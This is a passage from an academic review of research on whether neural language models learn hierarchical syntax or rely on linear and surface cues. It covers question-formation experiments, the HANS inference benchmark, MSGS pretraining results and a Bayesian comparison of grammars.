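The other objectives leave out some or most of these terms, or replace them with a narrower choice.

| Objective | Information available | What enters the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | all earlier items | every item, 1–21 |
| Sequence-to-sequence modeling | the statement and tag, read by a separate encoder, and the question so far | the question, 12–21 |
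| Prefix language modeling | the same items, read by a single network | the question, 12–21 |
| Classification | the statement | a single choice among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" |
| Cloze completion | the statement, and the question with gaps where an auxiliary could stand | the contents of the gaps |

In cloze completion, the question would read "___ my walrus ___ move the dogs that ___ wait?" The correct answers are "does" for the first blank, nothing for the second and "do" for the third.

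Ahuja and colleagues tested the objectives on five tasks, training five copies of the network for each combination of task and objective. Four of the tasks were English question formation, German question formation, tense reinflection, and the passive task. For the German sentence "ihr Molch, der gegessen hat, kann lächeln" ("her newt, who has eaten, can smile"), the hierarchical rule moves "kann" to the front and the linear rule moves "hat". The fifth task, simple agreement, has no output sentence, so sequence-to-sequence modeling does not suit it. The network is given present-tense sentences and tested on whether it assigns a higher probability to "swims" than to "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks". The researchers did not use cloze completion for the passive task.

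Nearly all the networks handled ordinary test sentences, but only language modeling gave high scores on the generalization sets of all five tasks. Its average score was close to 100% for German questions, passives and simple agreement, and about 75% for English questions and tense. At least one copy reached 100% on each task, so the lower averages reflect large differences between copies. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the German task was easier because its grammar has more verb forms, which provide more cues to structure.

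The sequence-to-sequence network also scored well on tense, but probably without using the hierarchical rule. In that data set the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. The sequence-to-sequence network's tree-structuredness score stayed low throughout training. A simple classifier could recover a word's grammatical category from the network's final layer only 50% of the time, compared with 99% for the language model.

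The language models could have used the same shortcut, so for simple agreement the researchers checked every verb in each sentence. A network that always made verbs agree with the first noun would get every verb right in 33% of sentences, and the language models did much better.

The researchers varied the depth, the width and the number of attention heads (units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights) to see whether the other objectives had done worse only because of unsuitable settings. On English questions, none of them matched the language models' 76% in this comparison. The closest was a 12-layer prefix language model, which averaged 60% and reached 100% in three of five copies. On German questions and passives, some prefix language models did as well as the language models, but only when each word of the statement could draw on earlier words alone, as in language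 modeling. Predicting the statement therefore helps but isn't always necessary.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja and colleagues found that changing the objective also helped a recurrent network. A two-layer GRU trained on English questions generalized hierarchically under language modeling but not under sequence-to-sequence modeling. This weakens the 2020 case for built-in trees, which rested on networks trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective, but doesn't overturn it. Ahuja and colleagues report GRU results only for questions, and it was on tense that the GRU of McCoy and colleagues had failed to generalize hierarchically.

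### Two rules in one network

A network that switches rules late in training could be discarding the linear rule, or it could keep both rules and change which one dominates. To find out, Ahuja and colleagues searched trained networks for smaller networks inside them. Their transformers had 48 attention heads, eight in each of six layers. The researchers froze all the weights and added a gate to each head that could switch it off. They then trained only the gates, with a penalty for each head left on.

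They did this in three ways, which differed in the data used to train the gates:

- With the ambiguous training data, the procedure should find a compressed version of the whole network.
- With 100 examples from the generalization set, it should find a part that follows the hierarchical rule, if there is one.
- With the training data and a reward for getting those 100 examples wrong, it should find a part that follows the linear rule.

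They first applied all three methods to a language model that had trained on questions for 15,000 steps and scored 30% on the generalization set. The first method switched off about 80% of the heads and left a network that scored 23%. The second found a subnetwork that scored 100%, and the third found one that scored 0% but handled ordinary sentences perfectly. So the same weights already contained a working version of each rule.

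The researchers repeated the search every 1,000 steps to see when each subnetwork formed. The linear one appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored 5%. Both remained for most of the rest of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

The 100 hierarchical examples do not seem to be enough for the gates to create the rule they are meant to find, since the same procedure scored 25%, the level of chance, on networks with random weights. Changing the training data provided a stronger check. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, the search no longer found a hierarchical subnetwork. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the whole network generalized correctly within a few thousand steps, and 128 searches with different settings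 found no linear subnetwork. The linear rule seems never to form when learning it would not help the network fit the training data.

The account does not cover every network. In transformers with only one head per layer, the search usually found neither subnetwork, although these networks scored 70% on average, more than those with four heads per layer. The coexistence of two rules also does not explain why the hierarchical one takes so long to become dominant, a question Ahuja and colleagues leave open.

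### Training on meaning

Unlike children, the networks so far had only words to learn from. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, added a third kind of example to the copying and question-formation data. In these the network translated a statement into a logical formula. "The newt does sleep", for instance, became

Sleep(ιx.Newt(x))

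which means that the x that is a newt sleeps. The questions in the training data remained ambiguous.

They first used sequence-to-sequence transformers and stopped training early, as Petty and Frank had done. The networks chose the hierarchical auxiliary 5% of the time when trained on words alone and 60% of the time when trained with the formulas.

Yedetore and Kim then trained larger networks for 300,000 steps, with ten copies in each condition. Sequence-to-sequence networks trained on words alone were still below 50% after 100,000 steps, so longer training alone does not produce the switch. With the formulas, they mostly stayed above 75% from about step 10,000. Language models trained on words alone switched late, and some copies reached 100% while others ended with only a slight preference. With the formulas, they switched much sooner and differed less from one another.

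The order of symbols in the formulas might have revealed the correct question. If the main auxiliary is "don't", the formula begins with a negation sign, much as the correct question begins with "don't". To test this, the researchers replaced negation with tense and put the main verb's tense marker at the end of the formula. The benefit remained, but it disappeared when the network copied formulas instead of translating sentences into them. The benefit therefore depended on linking sentences to their meanings, not just on practice with structured formulas.

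In other tasks, language models that had to put brackets around the main auxiliary quickly learned the hierarchical rule. Marking the main verb gave no benefit over training on words alone, and bracketing all the phrases gave results that varied widely between copies of the model. Yedetore and Kim suggest that the formulas help because they force the network to identify the main auxiliary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the formulas also helped sequence-to-sequence networks, and marking the auxiliary did not.

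The researchers describe their formulas as an upper bound on what a child could work out about a sentence's meaning. The result is relevant to children only if children form structured meanings of this kind before they settle on a rule for questions. Training with these formulas is also very different from ordinary training on text.

### The role of agreement

If models learn the hierarchical rule because they identify the main auxiliary, something in the plain question data must also lead language models to identify it. Yedetore and Kim suspected that this was the agreement between subject and auxiliary. To test this, they removed all plural nouns and verbs, which left the questions as ambiguous between the two rules as before. Of ten language models trained on this data, eight followed the linear rule on every test question from step 50,000 on. The other two chose the hierarchical auxiliary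 43% and 67% of the time after 300,000 steps. Models that also received formulas still learned the hierarchical rule.

This qualifies the 2023 result. In this setting, long training and language modeling are enough only if the data contain a cue that links the main auxiliary to its subject. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that agreement helped recurrent networks, but here it seems to determine the outcome for most copies.

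Agreement may also partly explain why the training objective matters. Some of the statements to copy, such as "my zebras that don't dance do chuckle", contain center embedding, in which a clause separates the outer subject from its verb. A language model has to predict "do" before reading it, and must use the grammatical number of "zebras" to choose between "do" and "does". A sequence-to-sequence network never predicts the input and can copy "do" directly from it, so training puts less pressure on it to learn which noun the auxiliary agrees with.

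Another experiment by Ahuja and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the copying examples, the language models' accuracy on English questions fell sharply, while accuracy on tense stayed about the same. But this also removed every training sentence with a relative clause on the subject, so agreement may not be the only cause. The explanation also doesn't account for the successful prefix language models, which didn't have to predict the statement either. Ahuja and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that a hierarchical grammar may be the simplest account of all the words in the data, even if the linear rule for questions looks simpler on its own. They support this with a Bayesian comparison of grammars.

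### Beyond small grammars

All of these experiments used artificial sentences with small vocabularies, and the networks saw each sentence many times. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. The 79 question-formation networks of Li and colleagues all handled ordinary sentences perfectly, but they split into two groups, one following the linear rule and the other the hierarchical rule. Ordinary training therefore makes it possible, or even likely, that a given network will learn the hierarchical rule, but does not guarantee it.

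DuSell and Cotterell are skeptical that ordinary training can supply the preference, because they class training long past convergence as a special condition, along with supplied parse trees, semantic representations and pretraining on large corpora. But extra training is less demanding than supplying parse trees, since it adds no information about the sentences, whereas a parse tree marks where the phrases are. Language modeling, the objective that worked best, is also the usual way to train large language models.

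There is some evidence of a similar delay in models trained on natural text. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 35 to 130 million weights on web pages, with little repetition. They tested the models on minimal pairs, each of which sets a grammatical sentence beside a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. For each pair, they identified the stretch of words needed to tell which sentence was grammatical and checked whether that exact stretch had occurred in the training text.

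On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs with familiar wording than on pairs with unfamiliar wording. The delay was longer than random divisions of the same pairs would produce. Muckatira and colleagues selected patterns on which the models improved at a measurable pace, and they dropped a sixth pattern that showed no delay, so the results don't indicate how common such delays are. The results also don't distinguish linear from hierarchical rules, because a model could extend a pattern from familiar to unfamiliar wording with either.

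Some linguists and cognitive scientists draw a broader conclusion from work of this kind. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject an argument they call the "String Statistics Strawman", which holds that language models cannot really learn language because language depends on hierarchical structure and the models learn from statistics about strings of words. They reply that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings, just as people who learn language from sound do not represent only sound. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, whose model learned the hierarchical rule when trained on a more realistic objective, where earlier networks had learned a linear one.

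Their reply is evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible, since even one network that learns the hierarchical rule from ambiguous strings is a counterexample. It is weaker evidence that training reliably produces the preference, given the 75% averages and the dependence on agreement. Futrell and Mahowald write that the models' "latent parses can be wrong" and that their representations do not always generalize as human ones seem to.

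## The view that models learn syntax and still use surface cues

Ahuja and colleagues searched partly trained networks for subnetworks and found that a network can contain a working version of the hierarchical rule and still give the linear answer. On the third view, this is common, and a model uses a surface cue wherever that cue predicted the right answers in training. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where syntax only helps the model reach the answer, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

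### Judging inferences by word overlap

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. With the second method, it would also wrongly label "The judge paid the actor" as entailed.

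McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to tell such methods apart. It targets three heuristics:

| Heuristic | Assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
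| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. The first two are surface cues. The constituent heuristic is a wrong rule, but it is not linear because it depends on phrase structure.

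The researchers expected models to learn these heuristics from MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Among the MNLI pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis come from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so the lexical overlap heuristic is right 89% of the time. The other two heuristics are right about 95% of the time. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those by using negation as a second surface cue while still relying on overlap.

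HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the pairs, and all four models in the study were at least 93% accurate on that half for each heuristic. The table gives their accuracy on the other half, where the correct answer is "not entailed" and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | How it reads a sentence | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
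|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | as words without order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | as a string, with an LSTM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | along a supplied parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | as a string, with a transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

SPINN, the tree-structured model, did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which SPINN could use because of its structure. Its tree for "the doctor near the actor danced" does not group "the actor danced" as a unit. But SPINN's scores were still far below chance. It was right on only 3% of the pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

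Correct trees helped much less here than they had helped the Tree-GRU on question formation. In an inference task, the model must also learn what a difference in structure implies about meaning.

Unlike the others, BERT was pretrained on a large amount of general text before fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task. Other tests had shown that BERT is good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. But it got 0% on the swapped pairs. The researchers doubt that fine-tuning erased this knowledge. They think MNLI did not make clear how the knowledge applied to inference.

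To test this, they retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on all three heuristics, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Only DA, which has no access to word order, still failed on many pairs.

The models might have memorized the templates, so the researchers also withheld some templates from the added data. BERT's accuracy on swapped pairs rose from 0% to 100% even when it had seen no swapped pairs in training. On sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not entail "The senator saw the actor", accuracy rose from 1% to 93%. But when they withheld passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, accuracy on those fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably replaced one surface cue with another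 and learned to reject entailment whenever the premise was passive.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. The 95 crowdworkers in the study averaged 76% accuracy. They did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%), so their errors don't seem to come from these heuristics.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The original study used one fine-tuned copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

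On new MNLI examples, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Accuracy varied less on the types of pairs that nearly every copy failed, such as the misleading passives, where no copy got more than 4% right.

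These copies could hardly differ in what they had learned about syntax in pretraining, so the spread must come from how fine-tuning used that knowledge. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI equally well, and that a learner with weak biases reaches one of them more or less by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that copies that do well on the overlap pairs lie in a separate basin from those that do badly. Basins are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Continued training might not easily move a copy from one to the other.

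### Scores of later models

Later models do much better on some of the cases, so the 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested ten large models by in-context learning, in which a model sees solved examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. The prompt contained eight MNLI examples followed by a HANS pair. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on pairs where the heuristic misleads. The last column shows accuracy when the models had to describe the grammar of both sentences before answering.

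| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average | Average with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 98% | 86% | 88% | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 99% | 70% | 74% | 81% | 59% |
| Llama 2 | 99% | 78% | 27% | 68% | 51% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 94% | 48% | 49% | 64% | 58% |
| Flan-PaLM | 78% | 36% | 3% | 39% | 46% |

Lexical overlap had largely stopped being a problem, but the narrower heuristics still misled most models. The highest score in the table, from text-davinci-002, partly reflects a tendency to answer "no", since the model got only 72% of the true entailments right. Describing the grammar first lowered accuracy for most models. By contrast, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) proposes step-by-step reasoning as a possible remedy for shortcuts, after finding that examples in the prompt are not enough to remove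 them. The two papers are compatible, since Mueller and colleagues tried only one format for the descriptions and note that a better prompt might have helped.

Three results from 2026 come from small or older models. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of misleading pair, about as badly as in 2019. The best method tested for discouraging shortcuts raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%, though the 55% varied widely between runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports scores of 39% for a LLaMA model and 45% for a Qwen model after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI. Adding general guidance about the task in words raised these to 48% and 50%.

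The third result is more direct evidence about whether models have learned syntax they do not use. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that help link a word such as "what" to its place in the sentence, as in "What did she buy?" Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised the model's accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. Both changes are in the direction the third view predicts, but they are small. None of these experiments included a leading model of 2026, so they do not show how much of the problem remains in such models.

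### Syntactic transformations from examples in a prompt

Mueller and colleagues also tested the models on question formation and tense reinflection. The prompt contained up to eight examples that fit both rules, and the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences.

Eight of the ten models learned the tasks well enough to handle new sentences of the same kinds as the examples. Their results varied widely on sentences where the two rules give different answers. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 moved the correct auxiliary 97% of the time when the examples spelled out each sentence's structure as computer code. On the tense task, the models followed the hierarchical rule more often than not, and most of their errors came from making the verb agree with the nearest noun. Networks trained from scratch on such ambiguous data had often followed only the linear rule, so pretraining had evidently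 given these models some preference for the hierarchical one.

Errors on questions had a different source. The models tended to move whichever auxiliary was not negated, so they turned "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into a question beginning with "has". This pattern matches neither of the two rules under test, and the examples did not support it, because half of their verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that affirmative forms are more frequent, especially at the start of a question. If so, the models learned the cue from the pretraining text, and removing it from the task's examples did not stop them from using it.

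Size did not account for the differences between models. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code, has 34 billion weights but did much better on questions than Llama 2 with 70 billion. Mueller and colleagues think that the nested structure of code may encourage hierarchical generalization, though training on code gave no consistent advantage on HANS. They also point out that their results can't show why a model fails. It may represent the sentence's structure but still prefer a surface feature, as the third view holds, or it may lack a reliable representation and rely on a collection of approximations.

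### Sentence patterns and subject domains

Researchers have found surface cues in newer models that have little to do with word overlap. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied "syntactic templates", which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography often have this form, a model could learn to associate the form with geography. One model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence.

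Despite its name, this kind of template is a surface cue, because it records the order of word classes but not how the words group into phrases. A model that relied on one would be using grammatical information, but not hierarchical structure.

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, its own sentence pattern with neutral wording, then tested the models with the usual pattern and with another type's pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern and 40% with the other. The smaller models lost 41 to 51 percentage points, so the drop was no smaller in the largest model.

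In the control conditions, replacing key words with their antonyms left accuracy at 90% or above, which suggests that the pattern's meaning had little effect on the models' output. But when the researchers filled the same part-of-speech sequence with random words, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%. If the sequence alone had been the cue, accuracy should have stayed high. The models probably relied on something closer to familiar wording, with the part-of-speech sequence as only one part of it.

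The evidence on models with their usual training is weaker. Shaib and colleagues replaced words in the prompts of a sentiment task with synonyms. GPT-4o was then 69% accurate on patterns they classed as belonging to the task's domain and 36% accurate on other patterns. But they had to infer which patterns belonged from which ones the model answered correctly in their original wording. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail on a version with synonyms too, so the method itself produces part of this gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these data, and they did not test models trained to reason step by step.

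*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar dependence on sentence frames in small transformers trained from scratch on invented words. In one condition, one sentence frame signaled that objects with the same name shared a texture. The models chose the right texture word at least 98% of the time when they saw the frame, but at most 24% of the time when they saw only the name.

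Word overlap may still inflate scores on harder tasks. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether large models can draw inferences from metaphors and finds that accuracy tends to be higher when the premise and hypothesis share more words. This is a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may be easier for other reasons.

### How pretraining changes the preference

HANS tests a model's grasp of syntax, word meanings and what counts as an inference all at once. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used simpler tasks to test separately whether a model can detect a feature and whether it prefers to use it. In its test set, MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), a model sorts sentences into two classes. In the training data, a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predict the class perfectly.

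One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has this feature and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, so detecting it requires finding the main verb. A surface feature might be whether the sentence contains "the". In the ambiguous training data, every sentence with an "-ing" main verb contains "the" and no other sentence does. In the test data, the two features no longer coincide. Warstadt and colleagues paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks. Not all the linguistic features are hierarchical; one is whether the sentence contains an adjective.

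They measured preference by the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on the test data. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 that it always follows the surface feature, and 0 that it prefers neither. They also ran control tasks in which only one feature predicted the class, and left out models that could not learn that feature.

The models were versions of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The team pretrained twelve of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public version, which was trained on roughly 30 billion. Most of the models passed most of the controls, even with little pretraining, but all twelve that the team pretrained relied more on surface features in the ambiguous tasks. Only the public version often used the linguistic feature instead, and it still used the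 surface feature much of the time.

The researchers then replaced a small share of the ambiguous training examples with ones that fit only the linguistic feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of clear examples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1%, the largest share tested |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
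| about 30 billion | around 0% |

More pretraining therefore made it easier to train the models away from their default long before it changed the default itself. The models also differed in other ways, since those pretrained on less text could also be smaller, and the public version had a wider mix of sources. Still, all of them were transformers without built-in trees, so the shift did not require such trees.

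The preference also depended on the particular surface feature. The models rarely used sentence length but strongly favored capitalization, such as title case. The public model usually used a linguistic feature instead of the word "the", although "the" predicted the class perfectly.

### Is weak hierarchical bias the cause?

SPINN, a tree-structured model, avoided few of these errors, which suggests that the lack of a hierarchical bias isn't their main cause. A preference for rules about phrases also wouldn't rule out the constituent heuristic, because that heuristic is such a rule. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) suggests that even models trained only on graphs of sentence meaning might learn to check how many symbols two graphs share.

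Similar errors occur in tasks without sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen mention an image classifier that labeled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars appeared with humans in its training data. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), small transformers learned to compute expressions such as (a − b) × c in steps. When c is 0, the result is 0 whatever a and b are. The models were more likely to skip the intermediate step when c was 0 or another number that often makes the result 0.

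One alternative explanation is that the surface cue predicts the answer too well. The counts from MNLI and the success of training on HANS-like examples support this. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in MSGS both features predict the training labels perfectly and models still differ in which they use.

Another explanation is that some features are easier to extract from a model's representations. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that two things predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions: how easily it can be extracted after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. In MSGS, more pretraining may have shifted models' preference toward linguistic features by making those features easier to extract, whereas Warstadt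 and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches models which features matter. The control tasks don't rule out a difference in extractability, because passing one shows only that a model can learn a feature from thousands of clear examples, not that the feature is as easy to extract as the competing one.

A cue that is easy to extract is likely to be learned early, and this can keep a model from learning anything else. Under the usual loss, the pressure to raise the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. This value is about 0.67 when the model is guessing among three labels, but only 0.01 once a surface cue has raised p to 0.99. The example then does little to push the model toward the intended rule. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes shortcuts in reasoning to training examples that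 reduce the loss efficiently without encouraging reasoning that generalizes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) had earlier treated such cases as a general problem, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports that research in this area indicates that networks tend to learn easier features when those are enough to classify correctly.

The order in which a model learns rules would help explain why copies of BERT behaved differently when only the order of their training examples and a few starting weights differed. But that order does not determine which rule a network ends up with, since transformers trained long enough on question formation often learned the linear rule first and then dropped it.

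Ease of extraction and order of learning are sources of inductive bias, so they are compatible with the claim that the wrong bias causes these errors. But they cast doubt on the narrower claim that the missing bias is one for phrase structure. Such a bias would probably help where the competing rule is linear, as in "The doctor near the actor danced". It would help less with "If the artist slept, the actor ran", because a model can parse that sentence perfectly and still not know that "if" leaves open whether the artist slept.

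## Whether the hierarchical rule is the simpler one

Which rule is simpler may depend on whether we compare the two rules alone or the complete grammars that contain them. Alone, the linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", is easier to state than the hierarchical rule, "move the main verb's auxiliary", and a program can follow it without any notion of a phrase. If training favors simple solutions, one might therefore expect a network to learn the linear rule. But a language model has to predict every word of every sentence, and forming questions is a small part of that, so comparing complete grammars may be fairer. A complete grammar can be shorter when it has phrases.

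A grammar with phrases is simpler because it describes how to build a noun phrase once and reuses that description wherever a noun phrase can occur. "The dog in the corner", for example, can be a subject, an object, or part of a larger phrase. A grammar that proceeds word by word has to describe the same sequence separately for each position, because a verb has to follow it when it is a subject, while the sentence can end after it when it is an object.

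### Weighing fit against size

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, turned this idea into a calculation. They scored each candidate grammar G on a body of data D with Bayes' rule:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G)

The prior, p(G), is higher for smaller grammars. The likelihood, p(D | G), is the probability that the grammar would generate the observed data, D, so it falls when a grammar allows many sentences that never occur. The posterior, p(G | D), is proportional to the product of the two and is highest for the grammar that best balances size and fit. Perfors and colleagues found that an ideal learner using this method on speech addressed to children would choose a hierarchical grammar without an inborn preference for one.

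Their learner does need to be able to represent hierarchical grammars from the start, so the result concerns bias and leaves open where that ability comes from.

Ahuja and colleagues used the same method to explain why their language models had learned the hierarchical rule. They chose the simple agreement task, in which a model predicts the form of a verb, and wrote grammars for it by hand. A grammar is a set of productions, which are rules that replace one symbol with others. Terminals are the symbols that appear in the finished sentence, which in these grammars are word classes such as "singular noun". Nonterminals are symbols that productions must expand further, such as the symbol for a noun phrase.

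| Grammar | Form of its productions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | A → B C, or A → b | phrases inside phrases; the verb agrees with its subject |
| Regular | A → b C, or A → b | one word class at a time, left to right; the verb agrees with the most recent noun |
| Flat | S → b₁ b₂ … bₙ | a list of memorized sentence patterns |
| One-state | any word class may follow any other | no constraint on order |

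Capital letters are nonterminals and small letters are terminals. Flat and one-state grammars are extreme cases of regular grammars.

The prior multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that go into writing a grammar:

p(G) = p(n) × Πₖ [ p(Pₖ) × p(θₖ) × Πᵢ p(Rₖᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of nonterminals, Pₖ is the number of productions for the k-th nonterminal, θₖ is the set of probabilities for those productions, and Rₖᵢ is the right-hand side of one production. The researchers used the geometric distribution (1 − q)ˣ⁻¹q for both n and Pₖ, where x is the value of n or Pₖ. They set q to 0.5, so each additional nonterminal or production halves this part of the prior. The choice of symbols on each production's right-hand side lowers the prior further.

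### Twelve sentence patterns and 120

Ahuja and colleagues built two sets of sentence types for the calculation. A sentence type is a sequence of word classes, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The smaller set had 12 types, all of which both the context-free and the regular grammar could generate. The larger set had 120, including sentences with relative clauses. Each grammar could also generate types that the other could not, and these served as the test.

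The table gives natural logarithms. For each set, the log posterior is the sum of the log prior and the log likelihood, and the value closest to zero is best.

| Grammar | Prior, 12 types | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 12 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 12 types | Posterior, 120 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −169 | −367 | −34 | −639 | −203 | **−1006** |
| Regular | −190 | −619 | −30 | −616 | −220 | −1235 |
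| Flat | −281 | −4567 | −30 | −574 | −311 | −5141 |
| One-state | −51 | −58 | −121 | −2297 | **−172** | −2355 |

The flat grammar fits best because it generates the training types and nothing else. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. But it needs a separate production for every type, which makes its prior extremely low. The one-state grammar has a high prior because it is tiny, but it spreads its probability over so many jumbled sequences that the training types become very improbable.

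With 120 types, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free one, by 23 natural-log units. But its log prior is lower by 252, because it needs 41 nonterminals and 63 productions, while the context-free grammar needs 25 and 38. The net difference of 229 makes the context-free grammar about 10⁹⁹ times as probable.

With 12 types, there is little to reuse, and the two grammars are almost the same size. The context-free grammar has 15 nonterminals and 21 productions, and the regular grammar has 14 and 22. Both now have a lower posterior probability than the one-state grammar. Compared with the one-state grammar, the context-free grammar has a log likelihood 87 higher but a log prior 118 lower. With 120 types, its log likelihood is 1,658 higher and its log prior is 309 lower, so the extra rules make it much more probable overall.

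Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences made from each set. With 120 types, the models chose the hierarchically correct main verb nearly 100% of the time. With 12 types, they chose it about 50% of the time, showing no preference for either rule. Changing the number of layers from 2 to 12 did not change this. The models therefore generalized hierarchically only where the context-free grammar had the highest posterior.

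### How much the calculation explains

The match is less close than it looks. With 12 types, the context-free grammar still beats the regular one by 17, which makes it about 24 million times as probable. A comparison of only the hierarchical and linear rules would therefore have predicted hierarchical generalization in both cases, but the transformers generalized that way in only one. The prediction is right only because the one-state grammar is also a candidate. But that grammar allows strings such as "the the swims", which a network trained on 50,000 grammatical sentences presumably learns are unlikely.

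The result also depends on counting each sentence type once. The researchers did this, following Perfors and colleagues, so that the grammars would describe syntactic patterns and not word frequencies. But the transformers trained on individual sentences. Repeating the data multiplies the differences in likelihood and leaves the prior unchanged. If every type occurred equally often, the regular grammar would have a higher posterior than the context-free one at about 11 copies of each type. In 50,000 sentences there would be more than 400 copies of each, and the flat grammar would have the highest posterior of all. So the argument shows that the hierarchical grammar is the better summary of the variety in the data, but it doesn't explain why a network should weigh variety over frequency.

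Other choices mattered less. The main comparisons came out the same way when the researchers varied q from 0.01 to 0.99. They also ran an automatic search for smaller versions of their grammars, in case a more compact regular grammar was possible, and the results were broadly consistent. They did not extend the calculation to question formation or tense reinflection, where a grammar would have to generate pairs of sentences.

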